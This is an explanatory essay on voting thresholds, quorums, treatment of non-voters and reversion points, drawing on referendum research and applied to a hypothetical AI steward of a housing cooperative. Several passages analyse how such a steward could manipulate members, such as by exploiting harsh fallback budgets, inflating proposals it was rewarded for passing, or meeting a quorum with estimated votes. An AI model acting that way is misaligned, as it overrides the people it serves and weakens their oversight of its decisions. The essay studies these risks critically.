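Biasi and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if California had kept the two-thirds rule. Districts would have invested substantially less but spent the money on much the same things. Student achievement would have grown 19 percent less. House prices would have grown about as much as they did. Biasi and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, because the extra spending should have held down prices if buyers had valued it less than the taxes that paid for it.

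These results favour the lower threshold, at least for school buildings in California. They don't show that every resident gained, and in the model a lower threshold can make voters worse off. Voters preferred extra classroom space, while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. A lower threshold makes it easier for a district to pass the bonds it prefers.

Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, compared California's school and community college districts, which got the lower threshold, with its cities and counties, which didn't, from 1995 to 2016. The districts were no more likely to propose a bond than before, but the amount they proposed rose by 59 percent and the amount voters approved more than doubled. Support for their proposals fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the comparison, which was less than the 11.7-point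 drop in the threshold. Officials apparently used the lower threshold both to ask for more money and to improve their chances of winning approval.

Areas that had approved little or no bond funding before 2001 gained the most. Racially diverse areas had approved about $18 less per resident than areas with the largest shares of white residents, and the change closed that gap. But the gap of about $50 per resident between the areas with the most and the least poverty grew. Grosz and Milton don't claim that diversity or poverty caused these differences. Milyo (2025), in *Comments on How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, suggests that poorer districts may have fewer trusted people to endorse a bond and less trust in local government.

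Milyo also points out that California changed several rules at once. To use the 55 percent threshold, a district had to list its projects, undergo annual independent audits, accept a cap on the tax rate and hold the vote at a regular election. Two thirds of its board also had to approve the proposal. Some of the extra support may have come from voters who trusted the audits, and a different turnout may have caused some of the change in results. Few states have data from before 2000 that could help separate these effects.

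Officials changed their proposals when the threshold changed, which is the most useful finding for an AI that drafts proposals as well as carrying them out. A steward trained to get its proposals passed might also respond to a lower threshold by asking for as much as the members will tolerate. The cooperative could copy California's safeguards by lowering the threshold only for itemised proposals with a spending cap and an audit.

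### Matching the threshold to the cost of a mistake

Rae and Taylor treated a wrong action and a wrong failure to act as equally bad. Without that assumption, the threshold should depend on the action. Let G be the gain from acting when action is right, and L the loss from acting when it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that action is right, the expected result of acting is:

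pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G). With invented figures, the cooperative's steward might face these choices:

| Action | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Act if the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a roof inspection | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Change the cleaning firm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Sell the garden | 50,000 | 450,000 | 90% |

The loss should include the money and effort needed to undo the action, so irreversible actions need more certainty. The formula can also justify acting on weak evidence. For example, a roof inspection is worth booking even if the roof is probably sound, because a missed leak costs far more than an unnecessary visit.

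The thresholds in the last column apply to the probability that acting is right, not to the share of members who vote yes. The steward should therefore not treat 11 percent support as the threshold for booking the inspection, or 91 percent as the threshold for selling the garden. How the vote share relates to the probability depends on what "right" means.

Suppose it means doing what most members want. In the earlier poll, 52 percent of a sample of 400 said yes. Assuming no other evidence either way, the probability that a majority of the whole group agrees is about 79 percent. If every member had been counted and 52 percent said yes, it would be certain that a majority agrees.

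Now suppose the question is one of fact, such as whether the roof leaks. Condorcet also showed how votes can serve as evidence. If both answers are equally likely at the start, and each member independently has the same chance c of being right, then the odds that the yes side is right are:

(c / (1 − c))^(yes votes − no votes)

If 60 members vote yes and 40 vote no, and each is right 60 percent of the time, the yes side is almost certainly right. If each is right only 51 percent of the time, the probability is about 69 percent. For a given accuracy, the probability depends on the lead in votes rather than the share, so 510 votes to 490 is as good evidence as 60 to 40. Independence matters just as much as accuracy. If the 60 who voted yes all relied on the same roofing firm's leaflet, their votes together are little better evidence than the leaflet alone.

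Many disagreements are about what people want rather than about facts. If 60 members want a larger garden budget and 40 don't, neither side has to be mistaken, and the steward must compare gains with losses. If each supporter would gain g and each opponent would lose l, total gains exceed total losses when the share of supporters is greater than l/(l + g). Here the vote share measures only how many people would gain.

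McGann's objection applies to this version too. If closing the lift would save 90 members 100 each and cost the ten who depend on it 2,000 each, the savings would total 9,000 and the losses 20,000. At those stakes, closing it would need more than 95 percent support to be worthwhile. If the building has no lift and the same ten members propose one, with the same sums at stake, they gain 20,000 and the other 90 lose 9,000, so 5 percent support would be enough. A single supermajority for all proposals can't serve the ten members in both cases, because they need a very high threshold to keep a lift and a very low one to get one.

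A steward can't just ask members for g and l, because members have a reason to exaggerate. Instead, the cooperative can sort actions into a few classes before any vote, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone, and give each class its own threshold. When a decision could badly hurt a few identifiable people, the cooperative can protect them by giving members who depend on the lift a veto over closing it, or by requiring support from both users and non-users. X similarly requires agreement across opposing groups before it shows a fact-checking note.

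## Setting a quorum and counting people who do not answer

A threshold applies only to the votes that members cast. If three of the cooperative's 100 members vote to sell the garden and nobody else votes, the vote is unanimous. A quorum prevents this, but a badly designed one also gives some members a reason not to vote.

### What a quorum is for

*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) identifies three concerns behind quorums. People may not accept a decision that few of them took part in. An active minority may win a vote it would have lost if everyone had voted. And some changes, such as those affecting a nation's sovereignty, may seem to need broad agreement.

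A group that sets its quorum as a percentage has to decide what total to use. Flater lists four options: all seats, filled seats, members present, and members who do not abstain. If ten of the cooperative's 100 memberships were vacant, a quorum of one half would be 50 members counting all seats, or 45 counting only filled ones. Online services similarly have to decide whether to count dormant accounts.

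### Why opponents stay at home

Suppose 45 members favour a plan to insulate the building, 15 oppose it, and the other 40 don't care enough to vote. The participation quorum is 50. The plan passes by 45 to 15 if all the opponents vote, but fails if they all stay at home, because turnout is then only 45. It also fails if up to four of them vote, but a fifth no vote would bring turnout to 50 and the plan would pass.

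An approval quorum of 40 yes votes removes this incentive. The 45 yes votes meet it whether or not the opponents vote, and a no vote can never help the plan pass.

The cooperative can switch from a participation quorum to an approval quorum without lowering the support it requires. With a participation quorum of 50 and a two-thirds threshold, a plan needs at least 34 yes votes. A plan with exactly 34 also needs at least 16 people to vote against it, so it fails for lack of turnout if nobody objects. An approval quorum of 34 yes votes requires the same minimum support without requiring anyone to vote against the plan.

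Boycotts also make it easy to guess how people voted, because when opponents stay at home, everyone who votes is presumably a supporter. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that this loss of secrecy allows social and political pressure. A steward that published a list of who had voted would make the problem worse.

In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half the electorate votes. Italy held five such referendums in June 2025, four on workers' rights and one to halve the ten years of residence that adults from outside the EU need before applying for citizenship. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the proposals, went to a polling station in Rome to declare that she would not vote, and encouraged her supporters to stay away, as Shelton (2025) reported in *Italy*. All five proposals failed because only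 about 30 percent of the electorate voted, although the citizenship proposal won about 65 percent of the votes and the other four won more than 85 percent each.

The boycott was probably not the only cause. In *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre also cites a lack of interest in the questions and in referendums generally, and reports that only two of the ten non-constitutional referendums of the past thirty years reached the quorum.

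Italy's constitutional referendums have no quorum, so opponents of a change must vote to defeat it. In March 2026 they defeated a reform of the judiciary with about 54 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 58.9 percent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026). The two votes concerned different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quorum.

### How quorums affect turnout

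Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, modelled a referendum as a contest between two parties, one for a change and one against it. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote, without knowing how many supporters it has. In their numerical example, the quorum has these effects:

| Participation quorum | Opponents' spending | Supporters' spending | Expected turnout | Chance that the change passes |
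|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Expected turnout is 50 percent with no quorum, but 35 percent with a quorum of 40 percent. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. A quorum of 25 percent makes the change more likely to pass, because the opponents stop campaigning and hope for a low turnout, but the supporters usually reach the quorum on their own.

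Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that a group should set its participation quorum at less than half the turnout it wants. In their example, a group that wants 40 percent turnout should set the quorum at about 12 percent. Zwart (2010), in *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome*, argues that the right quorum can make the result match the whole population's preference, but finding that quorum requires assumptions that Zwart considers unrealistic in practice.

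Evidence from real referendums supports this. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries then in the European Union. They found that a participation quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points, but they found no such effect for approval quorums. Countries choose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap in abstention.

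Starting in 1997, local property tax measures in Oregon needed a 50 percent turnout to pass. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of this quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all those extra voters had voted no.

### Whether approval quorums work better

*Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) makes the strongest theoretical case for approval quorums. It models individual voters who don't know exactly how many others will vote. Under a participation quorum, a no vote might defeat the change by denying it a majority, or pass it by bringing turnout up to the quorum. If all the other opponents stay at home, only the second can happen, so each opponent does best to stay at home too.

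A participation quorum can block a change that most people want, as in the insulation vote. It can also let through one that most people oppose. Suppose the cooperative's participation quorum is 30, with 35 members in favour of a plan and 45 against. If the opponents stay at home in the hope that fewer than 30 supporters will vote, and all 35 do, the plan passes by 35 to 0. Maniquet and Morelli show that under an approval quorum, members can never do worse by voting for what they want.

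Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg tested quorum rules on 216 students at the University of Heidelberg, in groups of nine. In each of 48 rounds, the computer assigned every student to a side and the students stated how much they would pay to vote. They earned 425 points if their side won and 25 points, representing a sense of civic duty, for voting, whatever the result. Without a quorum, opponents of change had a 46 percent chance of voting when a narrow majority was likely to favour change. That chance fell to 25 percent with a participation quorum of four, but only to 43 percent with an approval quorum of three.

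The experiment also included a rejection quorum, under which a change fails if enough people vote against it, even if more people vote for it. From the students' choices, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues calculated how often the status quo would win:

| Members for the status quo and for change | No quorum | Participation quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 3 | Rejection quorum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
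| 6 and 3 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 and 4 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 and 6 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

In every row, the participation quorum made the majority less likely to get its way. The approval quorum favoured the status quo by four points throughout. The rejection quorum favoured it most in close votes, so it suits a group that wants to make change harder when the opposition is organised.

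The approval quorum did less well in an earlier experiment by the same team. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, found that both kinds of quorum reduced turnout and led to boycotts, though the participation quorum did so more. That experiment did not reward people for voting itself, so the advantage of approval quorums may depend on some people voting out of duty.

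It may also depend on how much effort voting takes. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) models voting that always takes some effort. It finds that the two kinds of quorum usually lead to much the same behaviour when they require the same number of votes, because opponents who expect too few yes votes have no reason to vote under either rule. The outcomes differ only when voting takes little enough effort, and then only slightly. Vorobyev and colleagues still conclude that the best choice is often an approval quorum close to half of all voters, or no quorum at all. Members of the cooperative can vote by tapping a phone, so their case is closer to Maniquet and Morelli's assumption that voting takes no effort.

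An approval quorum doesn't solve the problem of apathy. In August 2025, Taiwan voted on whether its Maanshan nuclear plant, which had shut down in May, should restart if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. Lee (2025) reported in *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* that 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no. The proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, or 5,000,523 people. The same ballots would have passed it under a participation quorum of 25 percent, because turnout was 29.5 percent. But under that rule, opponents could have defeated it by staying at home, because yes voters made up only 21.7 percent of the electorate.

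### Facebook's vote of December 2012

In each of these referendums, missing the quorum kept things as they were. At Facebook, it let the company change them.

In 2009 Facebook introduced user votes on changes to its governing documents. A result was binding only if more than 30 percent of users took part. The first vote drew about 0.3 percent of 200 million users, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, and the company's general counsel said it would lower the requirement. The requirement was still 30 percent in June 2012, when 342,632 of 900 million users voted, as Silicon Republic reported in *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

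That November, Facebook proposed to end the votes. Under its rules, 7,000 comments on a proposal triggered a vote. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, wrote for the company that this rule encouraged users to post many comments rather than good ones. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* noted that the site's growth had made 7,000 comments too easy to reach and 30 percent turnout harder. The new documents would also let Facebook share information with affiliates such as Instagram, according to Adweek's *Facebook approves new Data Use Policy, Statement of Rights and Responsibilities*.

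Users had a week to vote on the changes. Of the 668,872 who did, 589,141 (88 percent) wanted to keep the existing documents and the rest supported the new ones. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, put turnout at less than 1 percent of more than a billion users. The actual figure was below 0.07 percent. The result would have been binding only if more than 300 million users had voted, about 450 times as many as did. Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the changes, including the end of voting.

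In Italy, the people who wanted a change had to reach the quorum, whereas at Facebook the people who wanted to stop a change had to reach it. If they failed, the decision went to Facebook, which had proposed the change. So if most people did not vote, Meloni's supporters could keep the existing law, and Facebook could replace its existing terms.

During the June vote, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice* accused Facebook of deliberately setting a quorum that users would not reach. But Facebook publicised the December vote through emails and news feeds, and Schrage wrote that users' comments had led it to clarify the documents. The quorum gave Facebook the final say, whatever the company intended.

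Low turnout was a fair reason to doubt that the 88 percent represented all users, because the voters had selected themselves, but it was not evidence that users supported the changes. A random sample of a few thousand users would have been a better guide than the vote or its turnout, provided most of those asked had replied.

When a vote misses its quorum, the decision can also go to someone other than the proposer. In Dutch local referendums, the city council then votes on the question, according to *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*. An AI developer that lets users vote on a model's rules can check for Facebook's problem by asking who would get their way if nobody voted.

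### Four ways to count silence

In the insulation vote, 45 members voted yes, 15 voted no and 40 did not answer. With a two-thirds threshold, the result depends on how the steward counts the 40:

| Silence counts as | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 85 | 15 | Passes |
| Refusal | 45 | 55 | Fails |
| Absence from the count | 45 | 15 | Passes |
| An opinion to estimate | 45 plus estimates | 15 plus estimates | Depends on the estimates |

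Counting silence as consent saves time. Under Robert's Rules, a widely used manual for meetings, a motion can pass by "unanimous consent" if the chair invites objections and nobody objects. Flater points out that a group can then agree to something that no member supports (the Abilene paradox). Silence is also weak evidence of consent when members may not have seen the question. The steward should use this rule only for small, reversible actions, such as moving a cleaning day, and only when it knows that members have read the notice.

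Counting silence as refusal protects people who missed the question, but it lets inattentive members block a plan they don't object to. Requiring approval from more than half of all members has much the same effect, because neither silence nor a no vote counts towards that total. Either rule may be reasonable for a major decision such as selling the garden, but not for a minor repair such as mending a gutter.

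The usual method is to leave silent members out of the count, which works well if they would have voted roughly as the others did. The steward can calculate how differently they would have to vote to change the result. Here, a majority of all 100 members favours the plan if at least six of the 40 silent members do. Asking a few of those 40 at random may show whether that is likely.

### Estimating votes with AI representatives

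An AI system can also predict what silent members would have said. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name without consulting the user.

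The aim of each discussion is a single statement that the group can share. Agents can propose statements, and every agent ranks all of them. The website then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings. When an agent adds a statement, the website inserts it at the middle rank of each of the other agents' rankings, and they can move it later.

Starting a new statement at the middle rank can affect the result, although Low and colleagues call that position unbiased. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If a new statement, D, starts second in every ranking, the first voter's becomes A, D, B, C, and the others change in the same way. D then beats each of the other three statements by two votes to one, so it wins before any voter has considered it.

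Low and colleagues call this arrangement "lazy consensus". In open-source software projects, the term usually means that a proposal passes if nobody objects. Here it means that the website recalculates the winner whenever the rankings change, so participants never have to be present at the same time. Silence still matters, because an opinion an agent wrote stands until somebody changes it.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the website, only eight had ever revised one. The website sends each user a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions, chosen for its risk of misrepresenting them. Some users may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but others may never have read them. Correcting an agent's notes affects its future opinions but not those it has already submitted elsewhere.

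Opinions within a discussion also resembled each other more when agents wrote them from their notes alone. Low and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same, and the average was 0.745 for these opinions and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect test because users may actually agree. Still, the pattern suggests that agents were partly expressing the language model's usual views instead of their users'.

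Errors of this kind don't cancel out, so the model's usual answer can decide the outcome for the whole group. Suppose the steward knows from its notes the views of ten of the 40 silent members, five on each side, and gives the model's usual answer for the other 30. The insulation plan wins 80 to 20 if that answer is yes, but ties 50 to 50 and misses its two-thirds threshold if it is no.

### When an estimated vote should not count toward a quorum

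Votes that the steward estimates for silent members should not count toward a participation quorum, because the quorum is supposed to show that enough people took part. If they counted, the steward could meet any quorum by estimating a vote for every silent member. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort results while "creating the appearance of broad participation".

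Even accurate estimates of how people would vote can work against them. Suppose the 15 opponents of the insulation plan stay at home to keep turnout at 45, and the steward correctly predicts that they oppose it. If the steward adds their 15 no votes, turnout rises to 60 and the plan passes, which overrides their decision not to vote.

An approval quorum prevents this harm, because votes against a proposal don't count toward it. But the steward could still reach a quorum of 40 by adding 10 estimated yes votes to 30 real ones. It would then be supplying part of its own mandate, which is especially worrying if it also drafted the proposal.

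If a member tells the steward to vote yes on any repair costing less than 5,000, the member has made a choice and the steward only applies it. The cooperative can reasonably count that vote toward a quorum, provided the instruction clearly covers the proposal and the member can withdraw it. If the steward has to infer the member's view from an old interview, it is estimating, and it should ask the member to confirm the vote before counting it. A message saying "I will vote yes for you unless you object" is not enough, because it treats silence as consent.

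Estimates can still help the steward before and after a vote, either to redraft a proposal or to notice that the people who haven't answered probably differ from those who have. The steward should report estimates separately from the real votes and check them by asking a random sample of the silent members. If their answers often differ from its predictions, it should stop using the estimates.

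## Choosing what takes effect when a proposal fails

The reversion point also affects which proposals reach the ballot, because members who dread it will accept a lot to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal showed in 1978 how a proposer can exploit this.

### Romer and Rosenthal's model

The model describes a vote on public spending, such as a school budget. It makes four main assumptions:

- Each voter has single-peaked preferences over the size of the budget.
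- One agenda setter decides which budget goes on the ballot, and wants the largest one that will pass.
- Voters can take the proposal or leave it, but they can't put forward another.
- If they reject it, a reversion point fixed by law takes effect, and the setter can't change it.

Romer and Rosenthal had in mind setters such as school superintendents, who may want more money because they sincerely believe their service deserves it, not because they are greedy. In their model, the setter knows what every voter wants, everyone votes, and there is only one vote. The setter then looks for the largest budget that at least half of the voters like at least as much as the reversion point.

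If anyone could propose a budget, the median voter's favourite would win, whatever the reversion point. The median voter is the one in the middle when everyone lines up by favourite budget.

The reversion point makes a large difference when there is a single setter. As long as it is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it raises the budget that voters approve. Take a voter who prefers a budget of 50 thousand to a reversion point of 30. That voter's favourite must be above 30, so a reversion point of 10 would be even worse for them, and they would still vote for 50. Lowering the reversion point therefore never loses the setter a vote, so every increase that could pass before still can, and so can some larger ones.

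If the reversion point is at or above the median voter's favourite, no increase can win a majority, so the setter can do no better than to let the reversion point take effect.

### A steward that wants the largest budget

Suppose the cooperative's steward wants the largest maintenance budget it can get. All 100 members vote, and they say yes when they like both outcomes equally. If a member favours v thousand and the reversion point r is lower, the member will accept a budget as far above v as r is below it:

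largest acceptable budget = 2v − r

With a reversion point of 0, a member who favours 40 thousand will accept 80, because both are 40 away from what they want.

Under simple majority, the steward needs 51 votes. Only 40 members favour 50 or 60, so the steward must also satisfy those who favour 40, which limits the budget to 80 − r. Under a two-thirds rule, the steward needs 67 votes and must also satisfy those who favour 30, which lowers the limit to 60 − r.

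| Reversion point (thousands) | Final budget, simple majority | Final budget, two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 (no increase) |
| 40 | 40 (no increase) | 40 (no increase) |
| 50 | 50 (no increase) | 50 (no increase) |

The higher threshold protects members from the steward when the reversion point is low. It also blocks every change when the reversion point is between 30 and 50, because those budgets lie in the gridlock interval.

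With a reversion point of 0, a budget of 80 passes by 60 votes to 40, although every member would prefer a budget of 60. Romer and Rosenthal found the same possibility in an example about replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that costs more than any of them would like. They approve less spending when the old bridge is in better condition. Yet in a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, provided the new one is worth building.

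The model also implies that voters can gain by giving up some control. Suppose the cooperative lets the steward spend 30 thousand without a vote. Under simple majority, the steward gets a budget of 50 thousand. If it needs approval for any spending, it gets 80 thousand, and all 100 members prefer 50 thousand to 80 thousand. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base budgeting", which makes agencies justify their whole budget afresh, could lead to higher spending on services that nobody wants to lose.

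### Evidence from Oregon's schools

Oregon offered a good test of the model because its school districts had widely varying reversion points, which derived from their spending in 1916. If the model is right, districts with low reversion points should have approved larger budgets than otherwise similar districts with higher ones.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971, under a state law that allowed several attempts. Sixty-nine passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. In other cases, districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for months. This happened rarely, but often enough to make the threat of closure credible.

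Ladha and colleagues estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with reversion points just below that level proposed about 14 percent more spending than districts just above it, after allowing for differences such as income and tax costs. Below the threshold, the exact reversion point mattered little, because the schools would close anyway if the proposal failed.

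Voters' beliefs about the reversion point also mattered. State aid averaged $229 per student and would have continued after a failed vote, but voters behaved as if it didn't exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. Officials therefore benefited from voters underestimating how much money schools would have if the vote failed.

Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They also concluded that large districts used low reversion points and implicit threats of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. In the earlier study, Ladha and colleagues found that an extra dollar of state aid led to an extra dollar of spending, but Stevens and Mason found that large districts used the aid to replace local taxes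 almost one for one. The evidence is therefore more consistent on the reversion point than on what voters knew about aid.

Districts with different reversion points may also differ in ways that researchers can't measure. The "safety net" of 1987 offers a stronger test because it raised the reversion point for existing districts. Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point, as the model predicts.

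### How Oregon's safety net aged

The safety net kept schools open, but it soon caused other problems. By September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts depended on it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Critics called it a "safety noose". Gresham and Oregon City suffered particularly badly because the reversion point was based on the previous year's levy, which both had reduced by using other funds.

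*Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that the number had risen to 48 by May 1989. Josephine County's district had laid off 65 employees in two years. It had no physical education, music or art teachers, and had temporarily stopped all its school buses. State officials put it and seven other districts in a new category, "All Options Exhausted".

That month, Oregonians voted on a measure to update the districts' tax bases, which would have raised the amount they could levy without a vote. Districts that had spent two years on the safety net would have received their 1989 levy plus 12.36 percent, equal to two years of growth at 6 percent. Voters rejected the measure by 58.9 percent to 41.1 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The safety net was the reversion point in that vote, so it stayed in force. A group that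 expects its reversion point to go out of date should schedule updates when it adopts the rule, because it may not be able to agree on them later.

### Uncertainty, repeated votes and rival proposals

Real setters don't know exactly what voters will accept. In Oregon, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first budget vote. With perfect information, officials would have asked for so much that their budgets passed with barely half the vote. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), a setter with only one chance must choose between a modest proposal that will pass and an ambitious one that may fail. If the steward can be sure of getting 60 thousand and the reversion point is 0, it should ask for 80 thousand only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. Uncertainty can therefore protect voters from large demands, but it can also leave them with the reversion point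 when an ambitious proposal fails.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to setters who can propose again after losing a vote. It predicts that the setter will start high, in case a favourable turnout passes the proposal, and ask for less each time. Oregon's officials mostly didn't do this. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues suggest that officials expected more supporters to turn out as the school closures approached, although their sample of repeated votes was small.

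When votes are repeated, voters can also reject an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that this can remove most of the setter's power, but doesn't have to. Suppose the setter wants 100 thousand, the reversion point is 0, and the pivotal voter favours either 40 or 70. A voter who favours 40 would accept up to 80, and one who favours 70 would accept 100. If the setter starts at 100 and is likely to come down to 80, a patient voter who favours 70 will reject 100 and wait for 80.

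But the setter could start at about 40 instead. A voter who favours 40 accepts, but one who favours 70 has no reason to, because 40 and 100 are equally far from 70. The setter learns from a refusal that the voter favours 70, and can then insist on 100. This strategy beats proposing 80 at once if the setter thinks the voter is more than twice as likely to favour 70 as 40.

Proposals that cover several issues can give the setter even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies.

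| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The group starts with Z and votes three times. The winner of each vote becomes the reversion point for the next. All three voters prefer Z to W, so the setter can't replace Z with W directly. Instead it proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal wins by two votes to one.

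Voters who see this coming still can't stop it. If they reject Y in the first vote, the setter will use the remaining two votes to move from Z to Y and then to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. The group ends up with W, which every voter likes less than the policy it started with.

The method works if every policy except the setter's favourite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This is almost always true of policies with three or more dimensions, but usually false of a single budget figure. A setter can therefore gain by bundling the budget with other matters, even settled ones. It can also gain from a deadline, because it is considerably weaker when there is no limit on further votes and a majority can reopen any result.

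Rival proposals have the opposite effect, because if any member can propose a maintenance budget, the steward can't use the reversion point to get 80 thousand. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) used Oregon elections from 1980 to 1983 to test the related prediction that officials who may put two budgets to the same vote should prefer to offer only one.

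Proposals from the same setter don't really compete with each other. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who doesn't know what the other side wants offers a menu, and the other side picks an item or keeps the status quo. The proposer designs the menu for its own benefit, so a steward could offer budgets of 75 and 80 thousand and leave out one of 40 thousand.

### Comparing reversion points

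In the model, the best reversion point for the median voter is the median voter's own favourite. The steward could ask every member for a figure and use the middle one, which is 40 thousand here. Exaggerating wouldn't help a member who wants 60, because the middle figure would still be 40 if that member asked for 100. This works for a single sum, provided nearly everyone answers, but many decisions aren't about a single sum. Groups more often choose among five kinds of reversion point:

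| Reversion point | Whom it strengthens | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The proposer, if members need the service; its opponents, if they don't | Becomes harsher as members come to depend on the service |
| Last year's budget | Whoever got their way last year | Buys less each year as prices rise |
| The status quo, meaning the present services at their current cost | Members who are content with things as they are | Keeps up with prices, but also keeps services that nobody needs any more |
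| An outside standard, such as a surveyor's list of essential repairs | Whoever chooses and updates the standard | Depends on regular updates |
| The proposer's plan | The proposer | Stays current, because the proposer writes a new one each time |

A default budget of zero suits new and optional projects. If a plan for a roof terrace fails, the members don't get a terrace, and the steward can't use that outcome as a threat. Zero is a poor default for heating, because members would accept almost any budget to avoid a winter without heat.

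Using last year's budget as the reversion point gives the steward little power if that budget was reasonable, but it also preserves bad results. Suppose the cooperative starts with a reversion point of 0, and the steward gets a budget of 80 thousand passed. The next year, the members make last year's budget the reversion point. No increase can pass, and the steward will never propose a cut. If prices and the members' favourite figures rise by 3 percent a year, the median member's figure will take more than 23 years to reach 80 thousand.

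Keeping the present services avoids the gradual cuts that hurt Josephine County's schools, but it commits the group to paying whatever those services cost, and it may be impossible if a supplier closes. An outside standard can deal with both problems if somebody maintains it. Oregon's 1916 formula shows what can happen if nobody does, since its 6 percent annual increase did not account for how many pupils a district had gained.

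If the proposer's plan takes effect when a vote fails, its opponents have to win the votes instead of the proposer. Suppose last year's budget was 30 thousand and the threshold is two thirds, or 67 votes. If the steward needs 67 votes to change the budget, it gets no increase. If its plan takes effect unless 67 members vote to keep last year's budget, it can get 70 thousand. The 60 members who favour 20, 30 or 40 thousand would vote against the plan, but those who favour 50 thousand like 70 and 30 equally, so the opponents are seven votes short. Facebook's users faced a similar problem in 2012, when the company's plan took effect because too few of them voted.

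For essential maintenance, the cooperative would do best to fall back on an itemised outside standard that rises with prices and is reviewed on a fixed date. The standard should be close to what the median member wants to spend. If it covered only the bare minimum, the steward could use the threat of it to get members to accept a proposal they would otherwise reject.

### An AI as agenda setter

Romer and Rosenthal wrote about officials, and the Oregon studies observed officials, so applying their results to an AI steward is an inference. The inference is strongest when the same system drafts the proposals, predicts the votes and administers the fallback.

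An AI steward might favour large budgets because its developer rewarded it for getting projects approved, or because the supplier's fee depends on spending. The problem arises with other goals too. Under simple majority, the cooperative's members will approve any budget between the reversion point r and 80 − r (in thousands). With a reversion point of 0, they would approve either 5 or 80. With a reversion point of 60, a steward that favoured low spending could cut the budget to 20. The further the reversion point is from 40, the more the result depends on the steward's goal.

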